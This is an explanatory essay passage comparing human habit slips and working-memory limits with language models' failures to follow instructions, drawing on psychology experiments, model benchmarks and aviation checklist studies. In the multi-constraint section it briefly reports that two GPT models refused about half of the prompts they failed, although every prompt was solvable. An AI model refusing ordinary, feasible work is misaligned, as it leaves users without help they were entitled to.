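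In Reason's account, a practised routine runs with little attention, so a person mainly needs attention where the plan differs from the routine. If they are thinking about something else then, they do the usual thing. This explains why the wrong action is often smooth and complete, and why a beginner can't make this kind of slip. Researchers can test this account because wrong answers that come from habit should mostly be the usual answers rather than random ones.

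A language model can get habits from its training and from the conversation. Training makes some continuations probable before the user has typed anything, and the model also tends to continue patterns that appear in the conversation. Psychologists have examined rough human equivalents of both by studying habits that took years to form and habits that took a few minutes.

### Colour words and water jars

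In the Stroop task, a person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour and ignore the word. If "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue". Adults have far more practice at reading words than at naming ink colours, so a conflicting word slows them down, though they usually still answer correctly. *Electrophysiological Explorations of the Bilingual Advantage* gives the standard measure of this delay, which is the response time when word and ink conflict minus the time when they agree.

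Abraham Luchins created a new habit in the laboratory in his 1942 water-jar experiment. Participants had to work out how to measure a given amount of water using three jars. In one early problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same method solves the next few problems.

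The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method works, but so does taking 3 from 23. Most of the practised participants used the old method, while nearly all of those who hadn't done the earlier problems used the shorter one. In a later problem, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 and the target is 25. The old method gives 42, and many practised participants failed to find 28 − 3. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the critical problems, which helped many but not all of them.

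Using the long method to get 20 units doesn't break any instruction, because it produces the right amount. The habit causes an error only in the 25-unit problem. The experiment is still a useful comparison for language models, because the habit had formed minutes earlier, entirely from a run of similar examples.

### Giving models the psychologists' tests

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models came from 23 families and ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The researchers compared the results with published human data. For the Stroop task, these data came from 521 people, and the models worked through some of the same sequences of trials.

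In the text version, the model sees a word and a colour label and has to answer with the label. People were right 97.6% of the time when the two agreed and 92.5% when they conflicted, while models dropped from 92.6% to 55.5%. Most of the models' errors were consistent with habit. They answered with the word instead of the label on 37.6% of the conflict trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with 27 billion parameters or more |
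|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Stroop: answered with the word on conflict trials | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| Go/no-go: responded when told to hold back | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| 2-back: called an ordinary letter a match | 7% | 33% | 42% |

Most of the models' excess over people on the Stroop task disappears in the larger models. Only four of the nine gave the written word more often than people did, and the remaining difference in extra errors could be due to chance.

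In the go/no-go task, the participant presses a key for one colour and holds back for any other. Models and people did not differ reliably overall, and none of the nine larger models made a false press. The comparison favours the models, since people make these errors largely because they have to respond fast, and the text version has no time limit.

Habit is a less certain explanation for the Stroop errors. Suppose four in ten models took the task to be "repeat the word" and the rest did it perfectly. The group would score 100% when word and colour agreed and 60% when they conflicted, which is not far from the real result, but every error would come from misunderstanding the task. Hou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the trials where word and colour agree by reading the word, so passing them doesn't show that it understood the task.

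The text version also involves different competing responses. People have to suppress reading in favour of a skill they practise less. A model given two words has to choose which one to copy, and there's no obvious reason for training to favour the wrong one.

Pictures of coloured words are closer to the original Stroop test. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes a study in which Patel, Wang and Fan showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten words whose colours conflicted with their meanings. The model recognised the task and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. It had been given no instructions, so its errors were not instruction-following failures. In the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, according to Neuroscience News. The site attributes the fall to an automatic reading habit,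 but those two figures alone don't rule out that the model lost its place in the list.

### When a shared effect hides different errors

CogBattery's 2-back task shows that similar patterns of errors can be misleading. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter but not the one two steps earlier, as when the same letter appears twice in a row. Both people and models wrongly said "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters. A researcher who measured only this difference would conclude that the models shared a human weakness.

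But models also said "match" to a third of the ordinary letters. People said "match" to true matches 37 percentage points more often than to lures, while models did so only 5 points more often. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time, but leaving them out barely reduced the excess of false alarms. Comparing each letter with its immediate neighbour, the error Hu and Lewis found, would mostly produce false alarms on lures, so it can't explain the false alarms on ordinary letters.

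Averaging across models also obscures a large effect in CogBattery's flanker task, where the participant says which way the middle arrow points and ignores its neighbours. Conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 12.5 points for models and 5.9 for people, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models beat chance even when every arrow pointed the same way, and conflict can't lower accuracy much in a model that is already guessing. Among the 18 that beat chance, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 points more than it did in people.

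All but three of the CogBattery models answered directly, without written reasoning, and reasoning seems to matter a great deal on this kind of task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a flanker task with letters, where the neighbouring letters could call for the opposite answer to the middle one. Six open models were right on 40 to 60% of these conflict trials, compared with 93 to 96% for people. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47% without reasoning and 91% with it, while a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 64% without and 98.5% with. The reasoning models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to solve a problem that takes a person about half a second.

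de Langis and colleagues also tested how well models let go of an old rule. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to infer the current rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After 10 to 15 cards the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults sort 77% of cards correctly. On 12% they wrongly follow the old rule, and on 9% they make some other error.

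None of the models came close to that accuracy, but they rarely kept following the old rule. With the instructions that people get, Llama 3.1 8B was right 31% of the time, followed the old rule 2% of the time and made other errors 67% of the time. De Langis and colleagues explain this by saying that the models never properly learned the old rule, so they had no habit to break. Advice on strategy helped some models. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 32% to 52% when the prompt explained what to do after each kind of feedback and set the information out under headings. The researchers had compressed the larger models to fit their hardware, which may have reduced their accuracy.

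### Told one thing, shown another

A model that struggles to learn a sorting rule can still readily copy an earlier answer. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) sets an instruction against a run of examples that contradict it. In the simplest version, the user asks the assistant to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". The researchers then add a series of factual questions and write "EU" as the assistant's answer to each. Finally, the model has to answer a new question on its own.

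They tested 13 models with between 1 and 50 contrary examples. Five of the main instructions asked for a fixed word or phrase, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". The other eight asked for a full response, such as a Russian translation after a run of French ones, or JavaScript code after a run of Python. Each figure below is the smallest number of examples tested at which the model followed the instruction half the time or less.

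| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Never, up to 50 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 1 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 1 | 1 |

Four of the 13 models reached this point on fixed phrases after a single example. Llama 3.3 70B still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 examples, and Camassa and Shiller could not explain why. General ability did not predict how well a model kept following the instruction on fixed phrases. On full responses, models with higher IFBench scores tended to do better, but with only 13 models the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

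Most models kept following the instruction for longer when they had to write a full response. This may have been because they had to think about the question or because their answers varied from turn to turn, so the researchers tested each explanation with a separate task. In one, models sorted each question into "science" or "humanities", which required reading the question but only a one-word answer. In the other, they wrote a few sentences about a random animal, which produced varied answers without requiring them to read the question. GPT-5.2 followed the sorting instruction 17% of the time and the animal instruction 94% of the time. For Gemma-3 27B, the figures were 20% and 40%.

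Variety seems to help models that are quick to copy a repeated word, but that can't be a general rule. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main protection, yet the third model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the sorting instruction 93% of the time and the animal instruction only 73% of the time. It was also better at fixed phrases than at full responses.

Induction heads may explain the copying. These are parts of a model's attention that find earlier text resembling the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next. After ten questions each followed by "EU", they make "EU" much more likely after an eleventh. When the answers vary, there is no single token to copy. The study didn't look inside the models, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

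Better pattern-matching can make the problem worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task in which the model has to break a repeating pattern on request. Every model did badly, but in most families the smallest model got some answers right and the larger ones got none, perhaps because small models were worse at spotting the pattern. GPT-4 was one of the few large models to score above zero. A larger model may be better both at spotting the pattern and at following the instruction to break it, so size alone doesn't determine whether it will comply.

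The content of the instruction also mattered for Claude Opus 4.6, though it made little difference for most of the other models. It followed the instruction 87% of the time when told to say that it loved being helpful or that the earth is round, despite examples of the opposite. When told to say that it hated being helpful or that the earth is flat, again despite examples of the opposite, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. In the second case, the examples matched its training.

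### Warnings, reasoning and the sensible guess

A model that follows the examples is not obviously making an error. If an assistant gives 43 French translations and the user carries on without complaint, the user may well want French. A new employee who found such a record would probably think the same, but could also ask.

Models may copy earlier answers because they reasonably guess that the user wants them to. Camassa and Shiller tested a version of the prompt that removes this reason. They told six models that the user had written the earlier answers, that the user would stop doing so at some point, and that the models should "take care to always" give the requested word. On the "USA" task, Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54% and Gemma-3 27B from 8% to 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only about 8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was still at 11%. A guess about the user's wishes therefore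 can't account for all of the copying. The warning also repeats the instruction, so some of the improvement may come from the reminder rather than from knowing who wrote the answers.

Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 100% to 52% with the warning. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise, but the test used 15 conversations at each of several lengths, and chance is unlikely to produce a drop that large. Llama may have interpreted the warning to mean that the "EU" answers should continue for a while.

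Reasoning helped more than the warning did. With reasoning turned on, Hermes-4 70B went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full responses. GPT-5.2 reached 64% and 92%, up from 17% and 57%. (The study's main results put GPT-5.2 at 10% on fixed phrases without reasoning, and the two figures don't agree.)

The working that Hermes wrote before some of its remaining errors shows three different failures:

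- Told to translate into Russian after 43 French examples, it went back and forth and decided that the user had probably meant French.
- Told to answer "I hate being helpful", it decided that the assistant's programming must prevent negative statements, and wrote "I love being helpful".
- Told to answer "USA", it called the earlier answers a mistake, concluded "So the response should be 'USA'", and wrote "EU".

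The first two look like reasoning failures, since the model repeated the instruction correctly and then argued against following it. The first may not be a failure if the guess about French was sensible. The third is an execution failure, and resembles Luria's patients who said "I must raise my hand!" but did not raise it.

Asking a model to think about the conflict can also backfire. In another experiment, researchers asked each model, just before the final question, to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the examples. On fixed phrases, GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction rose from 10% to 33%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%. Sonnet had nearly always predicted that it would follow the examples, and that prediction became part of the text it continued from.

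Training can make models more resistant. Camassa and Shiller compared OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of its training. After learning to imitate good answers, it followed the full-response instructions 4% of the time. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 22%. A final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the general method that raised Tülu's IFBench score, brought no further improvement.

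Even a single contrary example can affect how a model follows an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model a new definition of a word, then one sentence that uses the word. How the model applies the definition depends on how the sentence relates to it. The sentence may change what the model takes the instruction to mean, which would be a comprehension failure rather than a slip.

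### Headings nobody asked for

Some habits form in training, before the conversation starts. For example, chatbots often put a heading above an answer because training has made tidy formatting likely, and the heading can break an instruction about how the answer should begin.

*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) found that habits can override instructions in a test of 18 models in Brazilian Portuguese. The models had to write short texts about classic novels, and the test used 59 kinds of constraint that a program can check. One prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to begin its answer with the word "Observando" ("observing"). The model put a heading on top, and the answer failed because its first character was the hash sign that marks a heading. Haiku did this on 13 different prompts. It also put headings above five acrostics, in which the first letters were supposed to spell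 a word.

The gap between the strict and loose scores gives a rough idea of how much these habits lower the strict score, because the loose check ignores formatting marks and can leave out the first or last line.

| Model | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 91.5% | 91.5% |
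| Sabiá-4 | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Some models lost nothing, so headings are a habit of particular models rather than a general limit on models. The gap is only an estimate, though, because the loose check also allows a stray first line unrelated to formatting.

The published examples are less clear-cut than the scores. In the "Observando" answer, both the heading and the first sentence below it began with "Observando", which most readers would probably accept, though the answer would have failed anyway because it was too short. One acrostic had to spell the three-letter word "CÉU" with the first letters of its lines and also have exactly eight lines, which seems impossible even without a heading.

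Ordinary grammar provides a clearer case of habit. One prompt asked for a short review of the novel *Iracema* with no more than four words ending in "-ando", "-endo" or "-indo", roughly the Portuguese equivalents of "-ing". Qwen3-235B used eight. Bonás and colleagues point out that such words are natural in literary criticism, so the model has to avoid its usual phrasing throughout. The comma after "However" in the example request is a similar case.

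But most models rarely broke bans. They avoided forbidden words, numerals and punctuation 99.1% of the time on average, the best result for any category. Many of these bans probably ruled out things the model wouldn't have written much anyway. A ban tests habit only when it covers something the model usually does, which may be why models can follow most bans and still add headings where they don't belong.

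### How alike the habit errors are

People and models make errors under some of the same conditions. Both are less accurate when a competing answer conflicts with the requested one. Even when they answer correctly despite the conflict, people take longer, and de Langis and colleagues found that models assign the correct answer a lower probability. In the Stroop task, people and models also often give the same wrong answers, although some agreement is inevitable when a task has only a few possible answers.

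Error rates mostly differ between people and models, but models don't always make more errors. Small models make many more Stroop errors than people, larger ones make only somewhat more, and the larger models made none of the go/no-go errors that people make under time pressure. It is still unknown whether people and models fail on the same trials. CogBattery used some of the same trial sequences for both, but it compares results by trial type rather than for each trial.

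There is little evidence that the errors have the same cause in models and people. Even in people, psychologists disagree about why some suffer more Stroop interference than others. The usual explanation is that those who suffer more have weaker control over their attention. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* measured brain responses while people only looked at words and coloured objects, a task that needs little control. The difference in timing between the two responses was related to how much interference each person showed. Some people may therefore make more errors because of how quickly they process words and colours, rather than because they have weaker control. Neither explanation easily applies to a model that receives the word and the colour label as tokens in the same prompt.

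The instruction-and-example study has no human comparison, but one would be easy to run. People could read the same transcript of questions answered with "EU" and then answer the next question. Luchins's results suggest that the examples might lead some of them to answer "EU" too, especially if they were in a hurry. But his participants had worked out the method themselves and had no explicit instruction to do anything else. With an instruction to answer "USA" at the top of the page, people might do much better than most of the models, or they might stop and ask which answer the experimenter wanted.

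## Following many instructions at once

If a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, it follows all of them with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 95% per instruction, it would follow all of five instructions 77% of the time and all of ten 60% of the time. To follow all ten 90% of the time, it would need about 99% on each.

The formula assumes that adding instructions leaves *p* unchanged. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply* by giving models up to ten compatible constraints adapted from IFEval. When they predicted joint compliance with ten constraints by multiplying the pass rates for each constraint on its own, the average error was 34 percentage points. When they instead used each constraint's pass rate in prompts with ten, the error was 2 points. Models therefore follow each instruction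 less reliably when others are present, and joint compliance is roughly the product of these lower rates. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only rule and 2% of the time when there were five others.

Models also grade answers poorly when the list of instructions is long. GPT-4o marked 66% of the answers as meeting all ten constraints, but a checking program passed only 21%.

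### Up to twelve constraints

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts that each contained between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds. In one sample prompt, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". One program discarded combinations of constraints that no answer could satisfy, and another marked the answers.

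Constraints passed 71% of the time on average when given alone, 41% in prompts with eight constraints and 29% in prompts with twelve. The formula 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), where *k* is the number of constraints, fits these rates closely, so each added constraint multiplies the average pass rate by about 0.922. The rate of meeting every constraint in a prompt fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

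| Model | Pass rate per constraint, alone | Pass rate per constraint, with eight | Joint compliance falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 66% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 30% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 12% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 41% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 15% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% success rate at three constraints or fewer. Some may have failed for lack of tokens rather than ability, because most models had 4,096 tokens for their working and answer combined. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth under that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. With a larger limit, DeepSeek fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, although all of those prompts had a solution.

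Models' compliance with constraints on the structure and order of sentences fell about twice as fast as their compliance with constraints on vocabulary. They always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across all prompts. Compliance with the rule that each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one fell from 86% to 30%, while compliance with the rule against using a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%.

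Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of structural constraints throughout the answer. The mix of constraints in the test may also contribute. Vasileva classes 14 of the 36 as depending on how the text divides into sentences, lines or paragraphs, so an added constraint is quite likely to disturb that division. Few constraints affect whether a particular word appears.

### Why more answers pass than the average predicts

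When prompts contained eight constraints, answers met each constraint 40.7% of the time on average. If answers met each one independently at that rate, about 0.08% would meet all eight. In fact 5.7% did, more than seventy times as many.

Part of the explanation is that 40.7% is an average over very different models. GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of constraints at that load, and 0.802 to the eighth power is 17%. Kimi K2.6 passed 14.7%, for which the same calculation gives practically zero. The average of these results across all 15 models is 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of it.

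Differences in difficulty between constraints raise joint compliance only if the easy constraints tend to end up in the same prompts. When constraints are picked at random, prompts that get easy ones are offset by prompts that get hard ones. Suppose that half of a large pool of constraints always pass and half never do. The average pass rate is then 50%, and a prompt with two randomly picked constraints succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the 0.5 × 0.5 expected from the average. Easy constraints may have clustered to some extent, because the program discarded about 82% of the combinations of eight, so the remaining combinations were not a random selection.

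Failures also cluster in the same answers, and there are signs of this within single models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of answers, but it did so in at least 50%. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 would have met all of them in 33% of answers if its failures were independent, but it also did so in at least 50%.

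Vasileva nevertheless describes the failures as nearly independent, because the average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067. But even a small correlation matters more with eight constraints, which form 28 pairs. If each constraint is met 40.7% of the time, the chance of meeting all eight is 0.08% when the outcomes are independent. With a correlation of 0.067, it rises to about 0.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of linked outcomes.

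Failures bunch together partly because a single failure can break several constraints. A refusal or an answer that stops early breaks most of them at once. If an answer must have five sentences and their first letters must spell a word, a sixth sentence breaks both constraints. The correlation between those two constraints was 0.50.

Models also seem to fail some prompts every time. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, success rates would have risen by as much as 51 to 54 points, but the largest gains were 22 to 24. Retries and a second pass to correct the answer each moved the halfway point by one or two constraints at best. Asking for a plan first had no consistent effect.

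Vasileva calls the collapse a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change at a particular point, such as water freezing. "Compounding" would be a more accurate name, because the fitted curve for joint compliance loses about 31% of its value with each added constraint from one to twelve. The 50% mark is just a convenient place to read the curve. Phase transitions in physics also usually arise because the parts of a system affect one another, whereas Vasileva argues that the constraints mostly don't.

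### What a near miss shows

Each answer in Vasileva's benchmark also gets a partial score. If the target is 50 words, a 48-word answer fails but scores 0.96. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average partial score and calls the difference the "comprehension-maintenance gap". A large gap supposedly means that the models understood the constraint but couldn't keep to it, which would make these execution failures.

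That is reasonable for a word count, since a model that had overlooked the target would rarely land within two words of it. But ordinary writing comes close to meeting some constraints by accident. A person unaware of a ban on the letter "k" will still write paragraphs in which nearly every letter is allowed. Vasileva also wrote deliberately impossible prompts, on which the letter ban had an average partial score of 98.4%, though only a third of the answers obeyed it. When a prompt required words that contained the banned letter, models almost always broke the ban.

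The gap therefore depends heavily on how generous the partial score is. A better measure would also score answers to the same prompt without the constraint, and count only the improvement over those scores as evidence of understanding.

In one of Vasileva's examples, the partial score is a poor measure of how well the models understood the task. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts would be the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and made corrections ("S2: 11. Need 10. Fix"), so it had clearly understood the instruction. Its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, which earned a partial score of 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.0 by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. This satisfied the instruction as written, but it isn't evidence that Llama understood the task better than Claude did.

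The gap does predict which constraints deteriorate fastest, with a correlation of magnitude 0.58. Each constraint's pass rate when given alone predicts this almost as well, at 0.57. The letter ban is an awkward case for the theory. Vasileva lists it among the constraints that deteriorate fastest because they need constant attention, but also among three that hardly deteriorate. The pass rates support the second description, since models obeyed the ban 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 51% of the time across all prompts.

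### Instructions that conflict

Failures in Vasileva's test may look nearly independent partly because the program had already removed conflicts between instructions. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) left conflicts in, arguing that nobody screens real prompts for feasibility. They drew between 1 and 20 constraints at random from a set of 22. All three models followed about 96% of single constraints. With 20 constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

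In one prompt with eight constraints, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to write valid JSON and broke four others. Two of those failures were unavoidable, because JSON has no place for a Markdown heading or a loose "Summary:" line at the end. The model could have avoided the other two, since JSON allows lower-case text, and putting the opening bracket on its own line would probably have satisfied the check for a short title.

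Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 possible pairs of constraints and found 15 that were logically impossible. They report that in about 12% of the others, models met both constraints significantly less often than the rates for each constraint separately predicted. For example, no answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, although the two are compatible. Their confidence interval for the 12% figure, 4.6% to 11.6%, oddly excludes it.

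Bunching and conflicts are both forms of dependence between constraints. Bunching raises the chance of following all the constraints, while a conflict lowers it because keeping one constraint makes breaking the other more likely.

If conflicts between constraints are part of the problem, resolving them in advance should help. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list, grouping related constraints and stating which took priority. The share of constraints that GPT-5-mini followed in the longer lists then rose by 11 percentage points. Sonnet did no better with the rewritten lists.

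### Hundreds of required words

Models can handle a much longer list if the instructions are simple and all of one kind. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every word until the list reached about 150. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them.

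The checker separated omissions from variants, such as "accountable" where the list had "accountability". Many models made both kinds of error about equally often on short lists, but omissions were much more common on long ones. With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every variant. Some omissions may come from lack of space rather than from lapses. When given 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly one word in three would have had to come from the list.

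Models missed words near the end of the list more often than words near the beginning, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Beyond 300, they missed words more evenly. The evidence on shorter lists is mixed. Purpura and colleagues found that most models did better on early constraints, but Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect in lists of ten, and position made almost no difference in Vasileva's prompts, which listed the constraints in random order. People typically recall the first and last items of a spoken list best, but there is no sign that models in general do the same.

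The IFScale scores are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun from May 2026, in which newer models scored 100% on 500 words, so the testers lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, concludes that developers can now write far longer prompts, though it acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

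In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven constraints. The two results are compatible, partly because the tests measure different things. An answer that includes 99% of 5,000 required words leaves out 50, so it still fails on joint compliance. Required words are also among the easiest constraints in Vasileva's test, because the model needs to use each word only once and one required word rarely interferes with another.

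How many instructions a model can follow depends on what they require and how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave the older GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. Models can handle fewer rules when they must follow all of them in the same answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on 10 to 160 rules, and according to Kutomanov, almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80.

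### How many instructions people can hold

Vasileva points out that a ceiling of five or six constraints is close to estimates of the capacity of human working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. George Miller put it at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four, with a range of three to five.

The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The best model in the test reached its limit at five or six instructions, while most of the others fell below half at two or three. The human estimates also measure how much people can hold in mind without looking anything up. A model has the whole prompt in its input while it writes, so it's more like a person who can reread the instructions.

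The human limit matters most for spoken instructions. The psychologists Immanuel Barshi and Alice Healy had people follow navigation messages modelled on those of air traffic controllers, which told them, for example, to turn left and then climb a level. People did well with up to three commands in a message, but accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. Three commands can contain more than three things to remember, because each includes both an action and a direction or amount.

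Adults remember less of a spoken sequence of instructions if they count backwards while listening. They remember more if they carry out the instructions than if they repeat them aloud. Jaroslawska, Gathercole and colleagues (2016), in *Following instructions from working memory*, studied why acting out commands helps children aged seven to nine. A test of how many instructions someone can recite may therefore underestimate how many they can carry out.

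### Written procedures and cockpit checklists

A written procedure is closer to a prompt, because the person can look back at it. The best-known estimates of how often people skip steps come from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It describes THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which engineers use to estimate the chance that an operator's error will contribute to an accident.

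| How the operator uses the procedure | Chance of omitting each item, up to 10 items | Chance of omitting each item, more than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item correctly | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Follows it without ticking items off | 0.3% | 1% |

If the operator should be using the procedure but isn't, the estimate rises to 5% per item. Assuming independent errors, someone with a 20-item list would complete every item 94% of the time when ticking them off, 82% without ticking, and 36% when working from memory. These planning figures rest partly on expert judgement, and the handbook gives them wide margins of uncertainty.

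Airline checklists show how people follow many instructions in real work. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights and noted every departure from procedure, however minor. Checklist use accounted for 194 of these, or 3.2 per flight. They included skipping an item, running the checklist from memory, starting it at a bad time, and answering without looking at the control in question.

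One of the airlines had 197 items across its checklists, so 3.2 departures per flight works out to about 1.6% per item. Crews can get an item wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% per opportunity. The rate for skipped items alone must also be lower than 1.6%. Berman usually couldn't tell whether a departure was deliberate, so the total mixes slips and lapses with violations.

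These rates are far lower than the failure rates in Vasileva's test, but the tasks have little in common. Checking that a switch is on is easy and pilots have practised it for years, whereas most people have never tried the hard task of writing seven sentences with matching word counts. None of these studies gave people and models the same set of instructions to follow at once, so they can't show whether people or models would follow more of them.

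### When one error makes another likelier

In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann assume that an error on one step makes an error on the next more likely, by an amount that depends on how closely the two steps are connected. An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence by considering, for example, whether the same person does both steps and how close together they are in time and place. In the formulas below, *N* is the ordinary chance of an error on the second step.

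| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | If *N* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a technician has to reopen two valves after a test and has a 1% chance of forgetting each. If the errors are independent, the technician forgets both once in 10,000 tests. If the valves are side by side and an analyst rates the dependence between the errors as high, the chance of forgetting both is 1% × 50.5%, or about once in 200 tests.

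High dependence makes the double error about fifty times as likely, but it also slightly raises the chance that the technician reopens both valves, from 98.0% to 98.5%. The overall error rate hasn't changed, so when errors coincide more often, more tests have none. This helps a little if both valves need to be open, but if the second is a backup for the first, it removes most of the protection. Similarly, at the same overall error rate, a language model follows all its instructions more often when its errors fall in the same responses.

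A checklist is meant to be a backup of this kind, and it fails if whatever caused the original error also affects the check. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over six switches and two rotary selectors on the air panel. When the first officer reads out "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one of the selectors and answers "Set".

In 2005, a Helios Airways crew left the pressurization system of a Boeing 737 on its manual setting. They missed it during their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) looked at 27 major US airline accidents that investigators blamed mainly on crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and didn't catch the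 omission with the checklist.

Errors were also concentrated in certain flights in Berman's observations. If checklist departures had occurred at random at 3.2 per flight, about 23 of the 60 flights would have had two or fewer. Instead, 31 flights did, while others had as many as 13 departures. Berman may have been more observant on some flights than on others, but crews flying together for the first time did make more errors of all kinds.

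THERP's formulas suggest that model errors, like human errors, are linked to some degree. When two steps have the same error rate, low dependence is equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, moderate to about 0.14 and high to 0.5. Vasileva's average of 0.067 is slightly above the low level. The three most closely linked pairs, including two constraints that both depended on the number of sentences, had correlations of about 0.5, which matches the high level. But pairs that depended on the same feature of the answer had an average absolute correlation of only about 0.11, between low and moderate. The match is only rough because THERP's figures come from analysts' judgement and Vasileva's from measurement.

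The same correlation has a much larger effect when errors are rare. For an operator with a 1% error rate, low dependence makes an error six times as likely after a previous one. In Vasileva's prompts with eight constraints, constraints failed 59% of the time on average, and a correlation of 0.067 would raise that only to about 62% after another failure.

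## Thinking longer, checking work and noticing errors

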